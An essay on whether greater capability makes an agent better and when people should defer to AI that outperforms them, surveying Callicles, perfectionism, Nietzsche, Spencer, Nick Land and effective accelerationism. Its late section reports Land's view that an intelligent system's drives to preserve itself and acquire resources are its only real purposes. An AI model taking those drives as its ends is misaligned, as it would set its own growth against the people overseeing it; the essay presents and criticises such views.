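# Capability as a measure of value, and deference to machines that outperform people

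## The two questions and the steps between them

Philosophers have disputed since antiquity whether being able to do more, or having achieved more, makes an agent better. They have also disputed when a person should accept the judgment of someone who does a task better than they do. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises both questions at once, because AI systems now do many tasks better than the people who used to do them, including some on which lives depend, such as reading medical scans. An observer might conclude that such a system is more valuable than the people it outperforms, that it should have the final say, or both. These are separate conclusions, and an argument for one may not support the other.

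An early version of both disputes runs through Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue of about 380 BC. One of the speakers, an Athenian aristocrat called Callicles, regards ordinary morality as a device of the weak. The weak are many, they make the laws, and they call it unjust to have more than one's neighbours because equality suits people who could never win more for themselves. Nature, he thinks, teaches otherwise. Among animals and among states the strong dominate the weak, and Callicles takes this to be justice in its natural form: the abler should rule the feebler and should also have more than they do. He cites the Persian king Xerxes, who invaded Greece, and Xerxes' father, who invaded Scythia. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus*, the argument is logically valid, and a modern reader will most likely object to its first premise, that observing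 nature can tell us what is just. (Both invasions, the entry adds, were notorious failures.)

Socrates instead asks what Callicles means by "superior", and Callicles answers that the superior, the better and the stronger are the same. Socrates replies that the many are then superior to the one, since together they are strong enough to impose their laws on him. The many believe that justice is equality, so by Callicles' definition equality is just by nature as well as by convention. Callicles protests that he never meant that a rabble with only physical strength could make the law. He now admits that a crowd can be stronger without being better, which contradicts his first answer. He then redefines the superior as "the more excellent" and, when Socrates presses him, as "the wiser". On this account, one wise man should rule ten thousand fools and have more than they have.

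Socrates next imagines a group of people who share a store of food. One of them is a doctor, who knows more about food than the rest. It makes sense for the doctor to hand out the portions, but it does not follow that the doctor should eat the most. If the doctor is the weakest person there, the doctor's portion should be the smallest. In the same way, the best weaver should not own the largest coat. Callicles complains that he was talking about statesmen, who have the wisdom and courage to run a city, and not about cooks and cobblers. Socrates asks again who the better people are, and "in what sphere".

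These replies leave open whether knowing more gives anyone a right to decide. The one about the crowd distinguishes power from excellence. The one about the doctor distinguishes ruling from getting a larger share, but it assumes that the doctor, being wiser about food, should be in charge of it. Plato himself wanted the intelligent few to govern the many, and in the *Republic* he compares the city to a ship that needs a trained navigator. Knoll argues in *Sophistic Criticisms of the Rule of Law* (2021) that Plato and Callicles disagree about the purpose of such rule, which Callicles wants for the rulers' own advantage and Plato for the common good.

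### Four claims about X

Callicles runs together several things that one might assert of a person, a group or a machine:

- X can do more.
- X's existence or activity is better.
- X is more often right.
- X is entitled to decide.

X's abilities are a matter of fact, and X's record of being right usually is too. Whether X's existence or activity is better is a question of value, and whether X is entitled to decide is a question about rights and duties.

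A widow is wondering whether to sell her house. Her nephew, a lawyer, can do more than anyone else in the family. He can raise a loan, draft a contract and clear the attic in a weekend. But he may be using these abilities to cheat her, so having them doesn't show that what he does is good. An old friend keeps the widow company every afternoon. Most people would call that a better use of time than the nephew's, yet the friend is hopeless at guessing what the house will fetch. A surveyor predicts the eventual price more accurately than anyone else, but has no right to sell the house or to decide that the widow should. The widow has that right, however badly she judges house prices.

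The steps from each claim to the next may sometimes be sound, but the case shows that each needs a further premise, which somebody has to state and defend. One could get from greater power to greater worth by adding that power is good in itself, or that this particular agent uses its power well. The step from worth to reliability could use the premise that people who live well also tend to judge well. The step from reliability to entitlement could use the premise that a decision belongs to whoever would make it best. That premise is more attractive when the decision is how to resuscitate a stranger than when it is where a widow should live. Some arguments don't use all four claims. The usual argument for trusting experts goes straight from their record to accepting their verdicts, and it implies nothing about their worth as people.

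### Capability, achievement and value

Capability is the power of an agent to bring about outcomes, whether or not the agent uses that power. A person who refrains from an action must have had the ability to perform it, as Vetter points out in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, so a surgeon on holiday is as capable as she was the week before. *Capabilities* (2024), a work in ontology (the study of what kinds of things there are), describes a capability as something that concerns what its bearer can do, may go unrealised, comes in degrees, and serves some goal or interest. The bearer can be a group, which is how Socrates' crowd can have a power that none of its members has. Philosophers often reserve the word "ability" for agents. In the usage of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a glass's tendency to break when struck is a disposition, not an ability.

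An achievement is a result that an agent brings about competently through its own effortful activity. Similarly, the philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but landing on the summit by helicopter hardly is, though climber and passenger end up in the same place. Winning at chess is also an achievement, unlike winning the lottery. Difficulty depends on who is acting. Tying one's shoelaces is easy for most adults, but it is an achievement for a man with one arm.

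A person can therefore be capable at a task without its being an achievement for them to do it. As people get better at a task it becomes easier for them, and at some point doing it no longer counts as an achievement. In Bradford's example, learning to drive is an achievement, but driving on an ordinary day afterwards is not. She also separates the question of what an achievement is from that of why it is valuable, and she answers the second with a form of perfectionism, the theory that a good life consists in developing and exercising certain abilities to a high degree.

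Being good *at* something is different from being good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008), Mack is a better thief than Jack. It doesn't follow that the world is better for having Mack in it. The "good" in "good thief" or "good knife" describes how well something meets the standard for its kind. Much of the praise people give capable colleagues and machines is of this sort.

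Philosophers distinguish two ways a thing can have value. It has instrumental value if it is good for what it leads to, as money is. It has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake, as many have thought pleasure is and some have thought knowledge is. The dispute is over the capability view, which holds that greater capability or achievement is the main criterion of the good. Both sides accept that capability is often useful.

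The word "criterion" is ambiguous, however. It can mean a measure of value, which rises and falls with it, or it can mean what value consists in. The mercury in a thermometer rises and falls with the temperature of a room, but temperature is not a length of mercury, and a match held under the bulb raises the mercury while the room stays cold. Units are also distinct from what they measure. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) mentions horsepower, a unit named after horses that also applies to mills and light bulbs.

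Someone who says that a society's technology shows how well the society is doing may mean that capability is a measure of value or that value consists in capability. The difference matters in the case of an empire whose machines and armies improve every year while nearly all its subjects live in misery. A person who had been using capability as a measure will say that the measure has failed, while a person who thinks that value consists in capability has to say that the empire is doing better every year in the respect that matters most. The two positions also need different support. Statistics showing that health and happiness have risen along with technical power would support using capability as a measure. They would not show that the power was what made those societies good, and someone who cares only about health and happiness could accept every figure.

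### What "outperforms people" leaves out

The claim that a machine outperforms people is incomplete without a task, a standard of success and a specified group of people. Romero and colleagues collect results from the mid-2020s that look contradictory. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, leading models scored 85 to 88 per cent, while experts in the subject averaged about 70. On tests of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, the best reached only 50 to 70 per cent of human performance. The results look contradictory because the tests used different tasks and compared the systems with different people. Models have improved a great deal since then, but this problem remains. Researchers often recruit people who are easy to find, such as graduate students or online crowd workers, and a system's result against that sample doesn't establish whether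 it would outperform a specialist or most adults in the world.

A score may mislead even when the task is clear. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) takes up the work of Firestone, who distinguishes performance, which is what a test records, from competence, which is the underlying ability. The two can differ because people and machines often take what is nominally the same test under different conditions. The standard of success also matters. A surveyor with the smallest average error may be badly wrong about thatched cottages, and the owner of one should care more about that than about the average. Socrates asked Callicles in what sphere the better are better, and the same question applies here.

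### Deferring, delegating and two kinds of authority

Deference means adopting another's verdict because it is theirs, without being persuaded by their reasons. The widow defers to the surveyor if she accepts the estimate on trust, but if the surveyor takes her through recent sales on her street and she comes to agree, she has learned something instead. Delegation means letting another make and carry out a decision in one's place. She could delegate the sale to an agent while thinking the asking price too low, or defer to the surveyor about the price and then sell to a young family for less. A doctor defers to a machine by believing its diagnosis because the machine produced it, and a hospital delegates to the machine by letting it order the treatment.

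An epistemic authority is a source better placed than oneself to get the truth in some domain. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts a more precise definition from the philosopher Jäger, which is relative to a person, a domain, a time and a goal such as forming true beliefs. A source is an epistemic authority for a person if the person correctly believes that the source is able and prepared to help them reach that goal, and if the source has this ability because it is in a substantially better position in the domain than they are.

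The definition makes authority a relation between two parties, whereas an expert has to be better than most of the community. A schoolgirl can be an authority on algebra for her younger brother without being an expert on it, and a system that beats the average doctor is not necessarily an authority for the best one. Lange thinks some AI systems already qualify as authorities, because authority depends on reliability and a superior position. Philosophers who require an authority to hold beliefs and be able to communicate reasons have grounds to disagree.

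A practical authority has a right to decide for others or to direct what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) contrasts a doctor's diagnosis, which is a reason to believe something, with a practical authority's directive, which is a reason to act. Star and Delmas begin from this bare idea of authority over action in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*. Such authority needs its own justification, and Raz's *The Problem of Authority* locates the difficulty in subjecting one's will to another's. A good record of finding the truth does not obviously remove that difficulty.

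The claim that someone is entitled to decide can also be stronger or weaker. In the weakest sense, a government may be justified in issuing and enforcing rules, whether or not anyone has a duty to obey them. In a stronger sense, it may have the power to create duties, so that a speed limit of 55 miles per hour obliges drivers to keep to it. In the strongest sense, it has a full right to rule, which includes both of these and a claim on its subjects' compliance. People who propose that a machine should decide something seldom say which sense they mean, and they often need only the weakest. For example, engineers may be justified in letting a system close a flood barrier even if nobody has a duty to obey the system.

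### Four combinations of answers

The first question is whether greater capability or achievement is the main criterion of what is good. The second is whether people should defer to artificial systems that do particular tasks better than they do. A person can give any combination of yes and no answers without contradicting herself. The second question arises, for example, for an amateur who is translating a Japanese novel and has a system that translates better than she does.

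Suppose she holds the capability view and defers. She cares about how much people and machines can accomplish together, and accepting the system's version of every doubtful sentence will produce more good translations. Callicles' position is roughly similar, with wise statesmen in place of the system.

She could consistently hold the capability view and refuse to defer if the achievement she cares about is her own. Using the system's sentences would give her a better book, but, like the passenger in the helicopter, she would not have achieved the result herself.

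She could also reject the capability view and still defer. She wants the novel in English so that her reading group can enjoy it, and a more accurate version is more useful to them. Similarly, most patients who defer to a doctor value health for the life it allows, and they don't need an opinion on whether skill makes the doctor a better being.

Finally, she could reject the capability view and decline to defer. She may be a value pluralist, someone who believes there are several basic goods, none reducible to another, and she may count saying things in her own words as one of them. She can then grant that the system is right about Japanese more often than she is and still keep her own sentence.

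In practice, few people would give the same answer about deference for every decision. The translator may accept the system's reading of a rare character but ignore its advice on the tone of a love scene. Neither choice commits her to letting it pick the next novel.

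## The view that achievement and the exercise of ability make a life good

The translator who prefers her own sentences to better ones may be stubborn, or she may believe that a life goes well when a person develops and uses her abilities. Perfectionism is the theory based on that belief. Its main rivals are hedonism, the view that a life is good to the extent that it is pleasant, and desire theory, the view that a life is good to the extent that people get what they want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), perfectionists think that some activities and relationships are good in themselves, whether or not anyone wants or enjoys them.

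### Aristotle's function argument

Aristotle set out the classic argument for perfectionism in the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in the fourth century BC. Everyone agrees that the highest good is happiness, he writes, meaning a life that goes well and not a cheerful mood, but the word alone tells nobody how to live. He tries to get further by asking what the function of a human being is:

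1. If something has a function, or characteristic work, then being good consists in doing that work well. A good flautist plays the flute well.
2. Carpenters and cobblers have a function, and so do eyes, hands and feet. It would be odd if a human being as such had none.
3. The human function must be peculiar to humans. Plants also feed and grow, and animals also perceive, so it is neither growth nor perception. What remains is activity that involves reason.
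4. The human good is therefore to carry out this activity well, over a complete life.

Aristotle concludes that a good life requires exercising one's capabilities, not just having them. He compares life to the Olympic games, where the crown goes to someone who competes, even if a stronger man is watching from the stands.

The argument has gaps. It isn't obvious that anyone or anything gave human beings their work, as people gave carpenters theirs. The argument also faces the problem of Mack, the better thief. Playing superbly makes someone a good flautist, but that doesn't show that spending her life that way is good for her. In *Prudential Perfectionism*, Dale Dorsey (2024) adds that Aristotle stipulates that he is looking for the human good. A person is many other things besides human, and Aristotle offers no argument that being human should settle what is good for her.

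### Which abilities count, and how much

Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993), the fullest modern statement of the theory, starts from human nature rather than function. On his account, a good life develops to a high degree the properties that make humans human. He then has to say which properties those are. Aristotle looked for something that only humans do, but lighting fires might pass that test, and so might having sex regardless of season, an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Fletcher points out in *Perfectionist theories of well-being* that if humans have no unique capacity, then by this standard they have no nature.

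Hurka looks instead for essential properties, which a thing cannot lose while remaining what it is. Gold, for example, cannot lose its atomic number. But humans share some essential properties with stones, such as being identical to themselves, so Hurka counts only those that humans have as living things. He identifies three: a bodily nature, which athletes develop; theoretical rationality, which people use to form beliefs; and practical rationality, which they use to form and pursue aims.

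A perfectionist who wants human nature to explain what is good can't choose the list of abilities by asking which ones are good to exercise, because the explanation would then be circular. Von Kriegstein says in *Perfection and Success* that Hurka is only moderately strict about this. Hurka argues directly for the principle that developing human nature is good, and then lets judgments of value help with the details. For instance, he considers several plausible accounts of what it would be to exercise theoretical rationality to a high degree, and picks knowledge as the most valuable.

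Nearly everyone forms beliefs and aims, so Hurka also needs a way to tell how well a person does it. He uses two measures, extent and hierarchy, which depend on the structure of an aim and not on its subject. Extent is how much time and space and how many objects the aim covers. Hierarchy is the degree to which some of a person's aims serve that person's other aims.

One way to measure achievements is by the extent of their aims and by how far those aims form a hierarchy. Suppose a woman rids a valley of malaria. She has to drain the marshes, which means persuading forty landowners, and to persuade them she has to learn the local dialect. Her neighbour also achieves four aims that year. He paints a fence, finishes a crossword, visits an aunt and learns to whistle. The woman's main aim has greater extent because it affects the whole valley for generations. Her aims also form a hierarchy. If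 each aim earns a point for every aim beneath it, hers score three, two, one and zero, a total of six, and his score nothing because none of them serves another. By the same measures, a physical law that explains thousands of observations ranks above thousands of unconnected facts, and a unified life ranks above a scattered one. Complex and difficult activities, including games, also rank highly.

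### Climbing a mountain and flying to the top

Gwen Bradford argues in *Achievement* (2015) that difficulty is central to achievement. She also requires competence, which excludes flukes. In an example from her *Failure*, Charlie, who has never played golf, swings wildly in the wrong direction, and a bird catches the ball and drops it in the hole. Charlie has not achieved a hole-in-one, however hard he swung. An achievement can still involve some luck, as the discovery of penicillin did, if the person broadly knows what she is doing.

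Bradford concludes that the value of an achievement must lie largely in the process. If it lay only in the product, spending several weeks climbing Everest would be worth no more than riding to the top in a helicopter, and being on top of a mountain isn't worth much in itself anyway. The flight is no achievement for the passenger, but it is a remarkable one for the pilot. Flying near the summit is so hard that when Bradford wrote, only one person had landed there, Didier Delsalle in 2005.

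Bradford thinks difficulty adds value because doing something difficult takes a great deal of effort, and exerting effort is exercising the will. She thinks the will is as characteristic of human beings as reason is, so a perfectionist should value its exercise too. The climber exercises her will when she keeps going in thin air, and her reason when she chooses a route and judges the weather. Bradford holds that because both go into a single ascent, the whole is worth more than the same effort and planning would be if they were unrelated. Philosophers call a whole of this kind an organic unity.

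Bradford's account is egalitarian. Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, points out that on this account, a child who solves a simple equation may achieve no less than a mathematician who discovers a new proof, if they try equally hard. Bradford can add that the proof is a more valuable product, but that value is additional to what makes any achievement valuable. Hurka's measures favour the mathematician, whose reasoning has far more structure. The two leading versions of the theory can therefore imply different answers about which of two people has achieved more.

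### Admiration, wasted talent and hobbies

Much of the theory's support comes from ordinary reactions. People admire Paula Radcliffe for running a marathon in record time, though crossing a finishing line benefits nobody. A hedonist can reply that success feels wonderful, but someone who only dreamed of winning might feel just as good, and few people would admire her. Bradford also imagines two novelists who write equally good books. Smith has the usual frustrations, whereas Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog and finds every page agonising. Bradford thinks Jones's achievement is clearly greater. The example is less decisive than she suggests, because a reader may be admiring Jones's fortitude rather than his novel.

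Regret at wasted talent is better evidence for perfectionism. Hirji adapts a story from Virginia Woolf about William and Judith, siblings in Elizabethan England with equal gifts for poetry. William goes to school and then to the London theatre, and writes classics. Judith does the housework, marries against her will and writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper. Her life seems to have gone worse than it should have, and Hirji thinks it would still be tragic if Judith had never dreamed of writing anything better and was pleased with her sonnets. Perfectionism explains that reaction, because Judith never fully exercised her ability. Theories that measure a life by pleasure or satisfied desire can't easily explain it.

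But the story is awkward for Bradford, because Judith had more to overcome than William. On Bradford's account, that makes her achievement in one way more valuable than his, and a fairer childhood might have made it less valuable. Bradford can reply that people underrate what it took for Judith to write at all. Hirji grants this, but she distinguishes the difficulty of writing a poem from that of getting the chance to write one. Overcoming the second difficulty is an achievement of determination, but it took the place of poetry Judith could have written.

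People also seek out hard projects when nothing requires them to. They bake bread and brew beer at home when they could easily buy better. Bradford treats hobbies as evidence of what people value, because people spend their leisure on things they do for their own sake.

### Pointless and wicked feats

One objection is that if difficulty is valuable, it seems people should wash their clothes by hand. Bradford doesn't deny that this would have some value. She replies that people usually have better things to do with the day, including more valuable achievements such as raising a family, and that obligations to others often matter more.

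This works for laundry because the washing takes up time. It works less well when someone makes a worthwhile task harder for no reason. A writer who injected chilli extract under her skin before starting an essay would need more effort to finish it. Bradford can say that the pain outweighs the gain from the extra difficulty, but it is odd to count any gain at all. Hurka has an easier answer, since the chilli adds nothing to the extent or organisation of the writer's aims. A follower of Bradford could use Hirji's distinction and value only the difficulty that belongs to the task.

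Wicked achievements pose a harder problem for Hurka. Had Xerxes conquered Greece, his aim would have ranked high on both measures, because it took in a whole country and had thousands of lesser aims beneath it. Hurka accepts such results and rejects the traditional claim that people can perfect themselves only by treating others well. His case against the conqueror is that perfectionist morality, as he understands it, requires everyone to promote the development of all human beings, and wars cut a great many lives short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a weakness in this defence. A theory that seeks the greatest total development could, in principle, require sacrificing people with little potential for the sake of those with a great deal.

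Bradford instead adds the value of the product to the value of the process. An excellent attempt that ends in a nuclear war may be bad overall, she writes, because the war is so bad. Her view gets the overall value right, but it implies that a skilful poisoning is in one respect better than a bungled one. Some people will accept this, since they enjoy films about clever robberies, but others will find it perverse that the poisoner's care makes his life go even slightly better. Anyone who condemns the poisoning needs some standard besides how skilfully it was done.

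### Effort without success, and success without effort

Competent failure is also a problem for perfectionists. A scientist who reasons impeccably from misleading evidence may end up with a false belief, but she has exercised her rationality just as much as if she had been right. A theory that values only the exercise of ability therefore gives us no reason, as von Kriegstein argues, to prefer knowledge to a reasonable mistake, or achievement to a well-executed failure. Yet most people think the Wright brothers would have missed something valuable if bad luck had kept their flyer on the ground.

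Bradford originally accepted that a failure can count as an achievement if the attempt was difficult and competent. In *Failure* she keeps this view but adds that abilities have aims. Practical reason is an ability to reach ends, so reaching one has extra value, and bringing about the outcome one was trying to avoid is bad in itself. In her partly fictional example, Alexander Graham Bell tried to make a hearing aid for his wife and mother and produced the telephone instead, which was bad as a failure but good overall. Bradford is inclined to think that most of the value lies in exercising ability, so a climber who reaches the summit does only somewhat better than an equally determined one who has to turn back.

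The revision makes the theory more plausible, but it weakens one of the main arguments for perfectionism, which is that a single principle explains why knowledge, achievement and other familiar goods belong on the list. Von Kriegstein observes that if perfectionists adjust the principle whenever it gives the wrong list, its fit with the familiar goods is no longer evidence for it. They then need a direct argument for the principle.

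Hirji's main objection to Bradford concerns people who succeed without trying hard. A virtuoso violinist, for example, might play a Paganini caprice perfectly and with ease. On Bradford's account, this isn't an achievement for him because it isn't difficult for him, while an amateur who struggles through the same piece may achieve a good deal. Bradford replies that the performance is an achievement by the standards of violinists in general, though not for him. She could also point to his years of practice as the real achievement.

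Hirji doesn't think this is enough. Suppose the virtuoso injures his wrist just before the concert. He still has the skill from his training, but he has achieved less than if he had played. The ease with which he plays is also part of what he can be proud of, because it shows how far he has developed his ability. Aristotle similarly ranked a person who does the right thing gladly above one who has to force himself.

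Hirji proposes that an achievement should test the limit of some valuable human ability, which need not be the will. On this view, the virtuoso achieves something great as a musician but little in perseverance, and the reverse is true of Judith. This seems to fit the examples better than an account based on effort alone. Someone who wants to keep effort in the definition of achievement can still agree that an effortless performance is a valuable exercise of ability. The change also moves the theory closer to the capability view, because it gives some weight to a highly developed ability even when using it takes little effort.

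### Why human abilities should matter

The objections so far have been about which exercises of ability are valuable. Philip Kitcher, in *Essence and perfection* (1999), and Dorsey, in *Three arguments for perfectionism* (2010), ask why human nature should bear on that question. Facts about the species may pick out abilities that nobody thinks worth developing. A perfectionist can exclude these, but if she does so because they are worthless, she is relying on her own judgments of value rather than on human nature. Dorsey doubts that any account of human nature, however convincing, would change people's minds about which lives go well.

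In his later paper Dorsey argues that the list probably includes too much and leaves too much out. Farming is a characteristically human ability, but developing it seems to do nothing for a person who doesn't care about it. A restful afternoon throwing cards into a top hat is surely good for Bertie Wooster, P. G. Wodehouse's idle hero, though it hardly displays human excellence. Bradford answers that seeking pleasure is itself part of human nature. Dorsey replies that having sex regardless of the season is equally part of it, so a list that includes Bertie's pleasure on those grounds must include worthless things as well.

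Dorsey also imagines that Neanderthals survived and now live alongside humans, with the same intelligence, jobs and friendships. If what is good for a creature depends on its species, then fundamentally different things are good for a Neanderthal and her human colleague, which is absurd. A perfectionist can avoid this by talking about rational beings instead of humans. Dorsey regards that as an improvement, but it abandons the appeal to human nature, and some humans lack the capacity for practical reason.

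He himself proposes that the relevant category is "valuer". A valuer flourishes when her values are coherent and fitting and the world matches them. Achievement has no special place in this version and matters to the extent that she values it. If someone wants to hear a Beethoven symphony and doesn't mind how, buying a ticket and going to the concert is as good for her as sitting in her chair while her husband puts on the record.

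Bradford (2016), in *Problems for Perfectionism*, concedes that perfectionists have trouble saying why developing the human essence is good, and calls this the deep problem. She answers that every theory of well-being faces the same demand. Hedonists, for example, have to say why pleasure matters. This is a fair reply to the general complaint, but it does not resolve the Neanderthal case. That case counts against tying the good to a species, but leaves open whether it is good for any rational creature to use its abilities well.

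### What the view licenses

The view's best-known defenders do not claim that achievement is all that matters. Hurka later gave up pure perfectionism. A review of his later book *The Best Things in Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists his goods as pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship. Hurka (2019) again describes achievement as one human good among others. Bradford says that difficulty is not the most important thing, and she thinks achievement is more common than people suppose. A subsistence farmer or a parent at home with small children may lead a life full of achievement without money or fame.

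The theory supports developing people's talents and gives a reason to regret a society that wastes them. It gives much weaker support to running people's lives for them. Most abilities can't be developed by compulsion, because using them well requires a person to direct herself. Some perfectionists also count self-direction as a good, and Hurka (2021) notes in *Perfectionism* that their versions of the theory favour liberty.

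It also does not follow that more output is better, because this theory of a good life is about what a person did herself. Some people think that great works of art and science have value beyond anything they do for human lives, and they may want as many such works as possible, but that is a claim about the works. Suppose two women each own a workshop that makes a hundred blankets a week. One learned to weave, found the customers and trained the staff, while the other inherited the business along with a capable manager and has never been inside. The blankets keep the same number of people warm, but only the first woman has achieved anything through the workshop.

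## The view that the growth of power and intelligence is the good

Perfectionists care which of the two women did the work that produced the blankets, but on an impersonal version of the capability view it makes no difference. On this view, the growth of power or intelligence matters, whoever has it, so replacing both owners with a machine that could do more than they could would be an improvement. Several well-known philosophers and biologists came close to this view, but each stopped short of fully endorsing it. Its recent supporters have far fewer reservations.

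### Spinoza and Nietzsche

The seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher Spinoza, in *Ethics*, uses "virtue" and "power" to mean the same thing. A person's virtue is their own nature, insofar as it gives them the power to do things that follow from that nature alone. A general who drinks against his better judgment lacks this power because he can't control his craving, however many soldiers he commands. Spinoza also argues that people have the most power when they understand things, and that those who live by reason, unlike Callicles' strong man, want the same good for everyone else.

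Spinoza also denies that nature has any aims. He says people call a half-finished house imperfect because they know what its builder intended, and then apply the word to animals and plants as if nature had also worked from a plan. He thinks nothing is good in itself. Music, for example, is good for a melancholy person, bad for one in mourning, and neither for one who is deaf. He still uses the word "good" for whatever helps people approach a model of human nature that they have set themselves, and he says that a thing becomes more perfect when its own power of action increases. He remarks that turning into a man would destroy a horse as completely as turning into an insect would. If he is right, replacing a weaker being with a stronger one does not benefit the weaker one.

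In *The Antichrist*, written in 1888, Nietzsche defines the good as whatever increases the feeling of power, the will to power and power itself in man. He defines happiness as the feeling that one's power is growing and that one is overcoming resistance. He regards life as an instinct for growth and accumulating forces. He condemns pity because it spreads suffering to those who feel it and preserves people whom natural selection would have removed. He says that the weak should perish and that others should help them do so.

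But in the next section of the book, Nietzsche says he is asking which type of human being people should breed, not what should replace humanity. He also rejects the idea that the future will be better because it comes later. He thinks the European of his own day is worth far less than the European of the Renaissance, and that higher types have appeared by luck in many different cultures.

### Spencer and Julian Huxley on evolution

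In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), the English philosopher Herbert Spencer tries to connect ethics to evolution. He defines conduct as acts adjusted to ends, and says it evolves as the adjustments become more complex and do more to sustain life. An oyster, safe in its shell, may live longer than a cuttlefish, but the cuttlefish does far more in an hour. Spencer therefore measures the amount of life by multiplying its length by its breadth, meaning how much the animal does in a given time. He concludes that the conduct people call good is more evolved than the conduct they call bad.

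Herbert Spencer thinks that the most highly evolved conduct preserves the agent, raises the agent's young and leaves other people free to pursue their own ends. It can therefore exist only in a peaceful society whose members help each other, and a successful warlord does not meet this standard.

The biologist Julian Huxley wanted a definition of progress that did not depend on human preferences. In *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* (1942), he described it as a rise in the upper level of biological efficiency, by which he meant greater control over the environment and greater independence of it. A mammal that keeps itself warm can hunt on a frosty night when a lizard cannot, and people with stoves and coats can live in places where neither could survive. A tapeworm is extremely well adapted, but it does not count as progress on this definition because it has no gut and depends completely on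 its host. When Huxley turned to ethics in a lecture the following year, he added respect for individuals and the development of things that people value for their own sake, so he evidently did not think that control over the environment was all that mattered.

### Land and intelligence that improves itself

Nick Land has no such attachment to human beings. He is an English philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and later wrote a blog from Shanghai. Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* traces his position to a 1993 essay in which he described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of humanity's resources. He comes closer to arguing for this position on his blog.

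Land starts from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's observation that almost any goal gives an intelligent system reason to preserve itself, be efficient, acquire resources and be creative. Most people regard these drives as means, but Land says they "exhaust the domain of real purposes", in a passage Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. He says that nature has only produced final values through the overgrowth of things that began as means, and that looking for purposes outside nature is incompatible with science. Intelligence helps with all four drives. Land also thinks that an intelligence that keeps improving itself will defeat one that serves somebody else's goals, so he concludes that intelligence improving itself is the only end that lasts.

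Land has another argument, which Jessica Taylor, in *Book review xenosystems*, considers probably his best. It adapts a familiar thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he is now opposed to killing. Land's pill would instead make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he can't predict. Land argues that anyone who refuses this pill must trust something more than intelligence as a guide to what is right, yet a person who reasons about whether to refuse is already relying on thought. He concludes that whatever people want, they should first want a greater intelligence, because it would know better how to get what they want and whether it was worth wanting.

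### The argument from thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in May 2022. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, its founders include Guillaume Verdon, who used the name Beff Jezos, and another pseudonymous writer called Bayeslord, and it soon attracted investors such as Marc Andreessen. The founders set out its basis in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

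1. Matter that takes in energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns more of it into entropy, or disorder.
2. The universe therefore strongly favours futures in which matter has adapted in this way.
3. Life, evolution and intelligence are cases of this adaptation. Intelligence speeds it up by finding patterns that help a creature acquire resources.
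4. Companies, states and civilisations adapt in the same way. Capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, because it moves resources to the organisations that can use them.
5. The universe therefore favours larger and more intelligent civilisations.
6. People should follow this tendency, which the founders call the "will of the universe", and accelerate it.

The founders add that they have no particular allegiance to biological life. Most free energy lies outside the solar system, and they expect intelligence will have to leave its biological form to reach it. Some supporters measure progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use.

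The second step goes further than the physics supports. It relies on the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter adapts, and on a theorem that compares the probability of a process with that of the same process in reverse. If a process produces an amount of entropy σ, in suitable units, it is *e*^σ times as likely as its exact reversal, or about 22,000 times when σ is 10. The theorem helps to explain why broken eggs do not reassemble themselves. But it doesn't compare two different futures, such as one with a large civilisation and one with a small one, so it doesn't show that the future with more entropy is more likely. For example, burning a stack of firewood would produce plenty of entropy, but the stack can sit in a shed for years without catching fire.

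The argument's goal also changes. The early steps are about turning energy into entropy, but by the end the founders want civilisation to turn energy into "utility", which is a very different aim. A forest fire produces entropy quickly, but nobody thinks this makes it useful. Taylor prefers Land's starting point, that living things and working machines reduce entropy locally, though she suspects that both ideas are too simple as accounts of what life is for. If the founders care about utility, they need to say what it is, and they can't get that definition from thermodynamics.

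They also use a theorem by the statistician R. A. Fisher to argue for free markets and against central control. The theorem relates the rise in a population's average fitness to how much fitness varies within it. Suppose half of a population of bacteria leave one descendant each and the other half leave three. The average is two. In the next generation, three-quarters of the bacteria belong to the faster strain, so the average rises to 2.5. If every bacterium had left two descendants, the average would have stayed at two. This suggests that variety helps a population adapt. But fitness here means only the number of descendants, so it can rise even when the faster strain is harmful, such as one that causes cholera.

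The movement's practical advice does not depend on any of this. Its founders want people to build more and fear new technology less, and they have said they support work on making AI reliable. Someone could agree with them because new medicines and cheap energy are good for people. It is harder to say whether the growth of power or intelligence would be good even if it did nothing for people.

### Going where nature is going

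Thomas Henry Huxley, Julian's grandfather and Darwin's best-known defender, gave a famous answer in his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893). He accepted that human moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that the immoral ones had evolved too, so the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist does. Evolution may explain how people came to have good and bad tendencies without giving them any new reason to prefer the good ones. Huxley thought society makes moral progress by resisting the struggle for existence. He later compared society to a garden, which survives only because the gardener keeps out the weeds.

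A reader's comment beneath *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* makes a similar point with a story about a woman with cancer. Her doctor says that he could treat her, but that it would be wrong. He tells her the universe wills her to die so that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body can nourish younger living things, and he spends the rest of the appointment explaining soil chemistry.

A defender of e/acc can reply that the doctor has misunderstood the universe, because a civilisation that cures cancer will capture more energy than one that doesn't. That may be true, but it makes the patient's treatment depend on how it affects the energy the civilisation captures. If she were old and the drugs were expensive, the civilisation might capture more energy by letting her die. Most people would treat her anyway if they could, and would feel no need to work out the effect on energy first.

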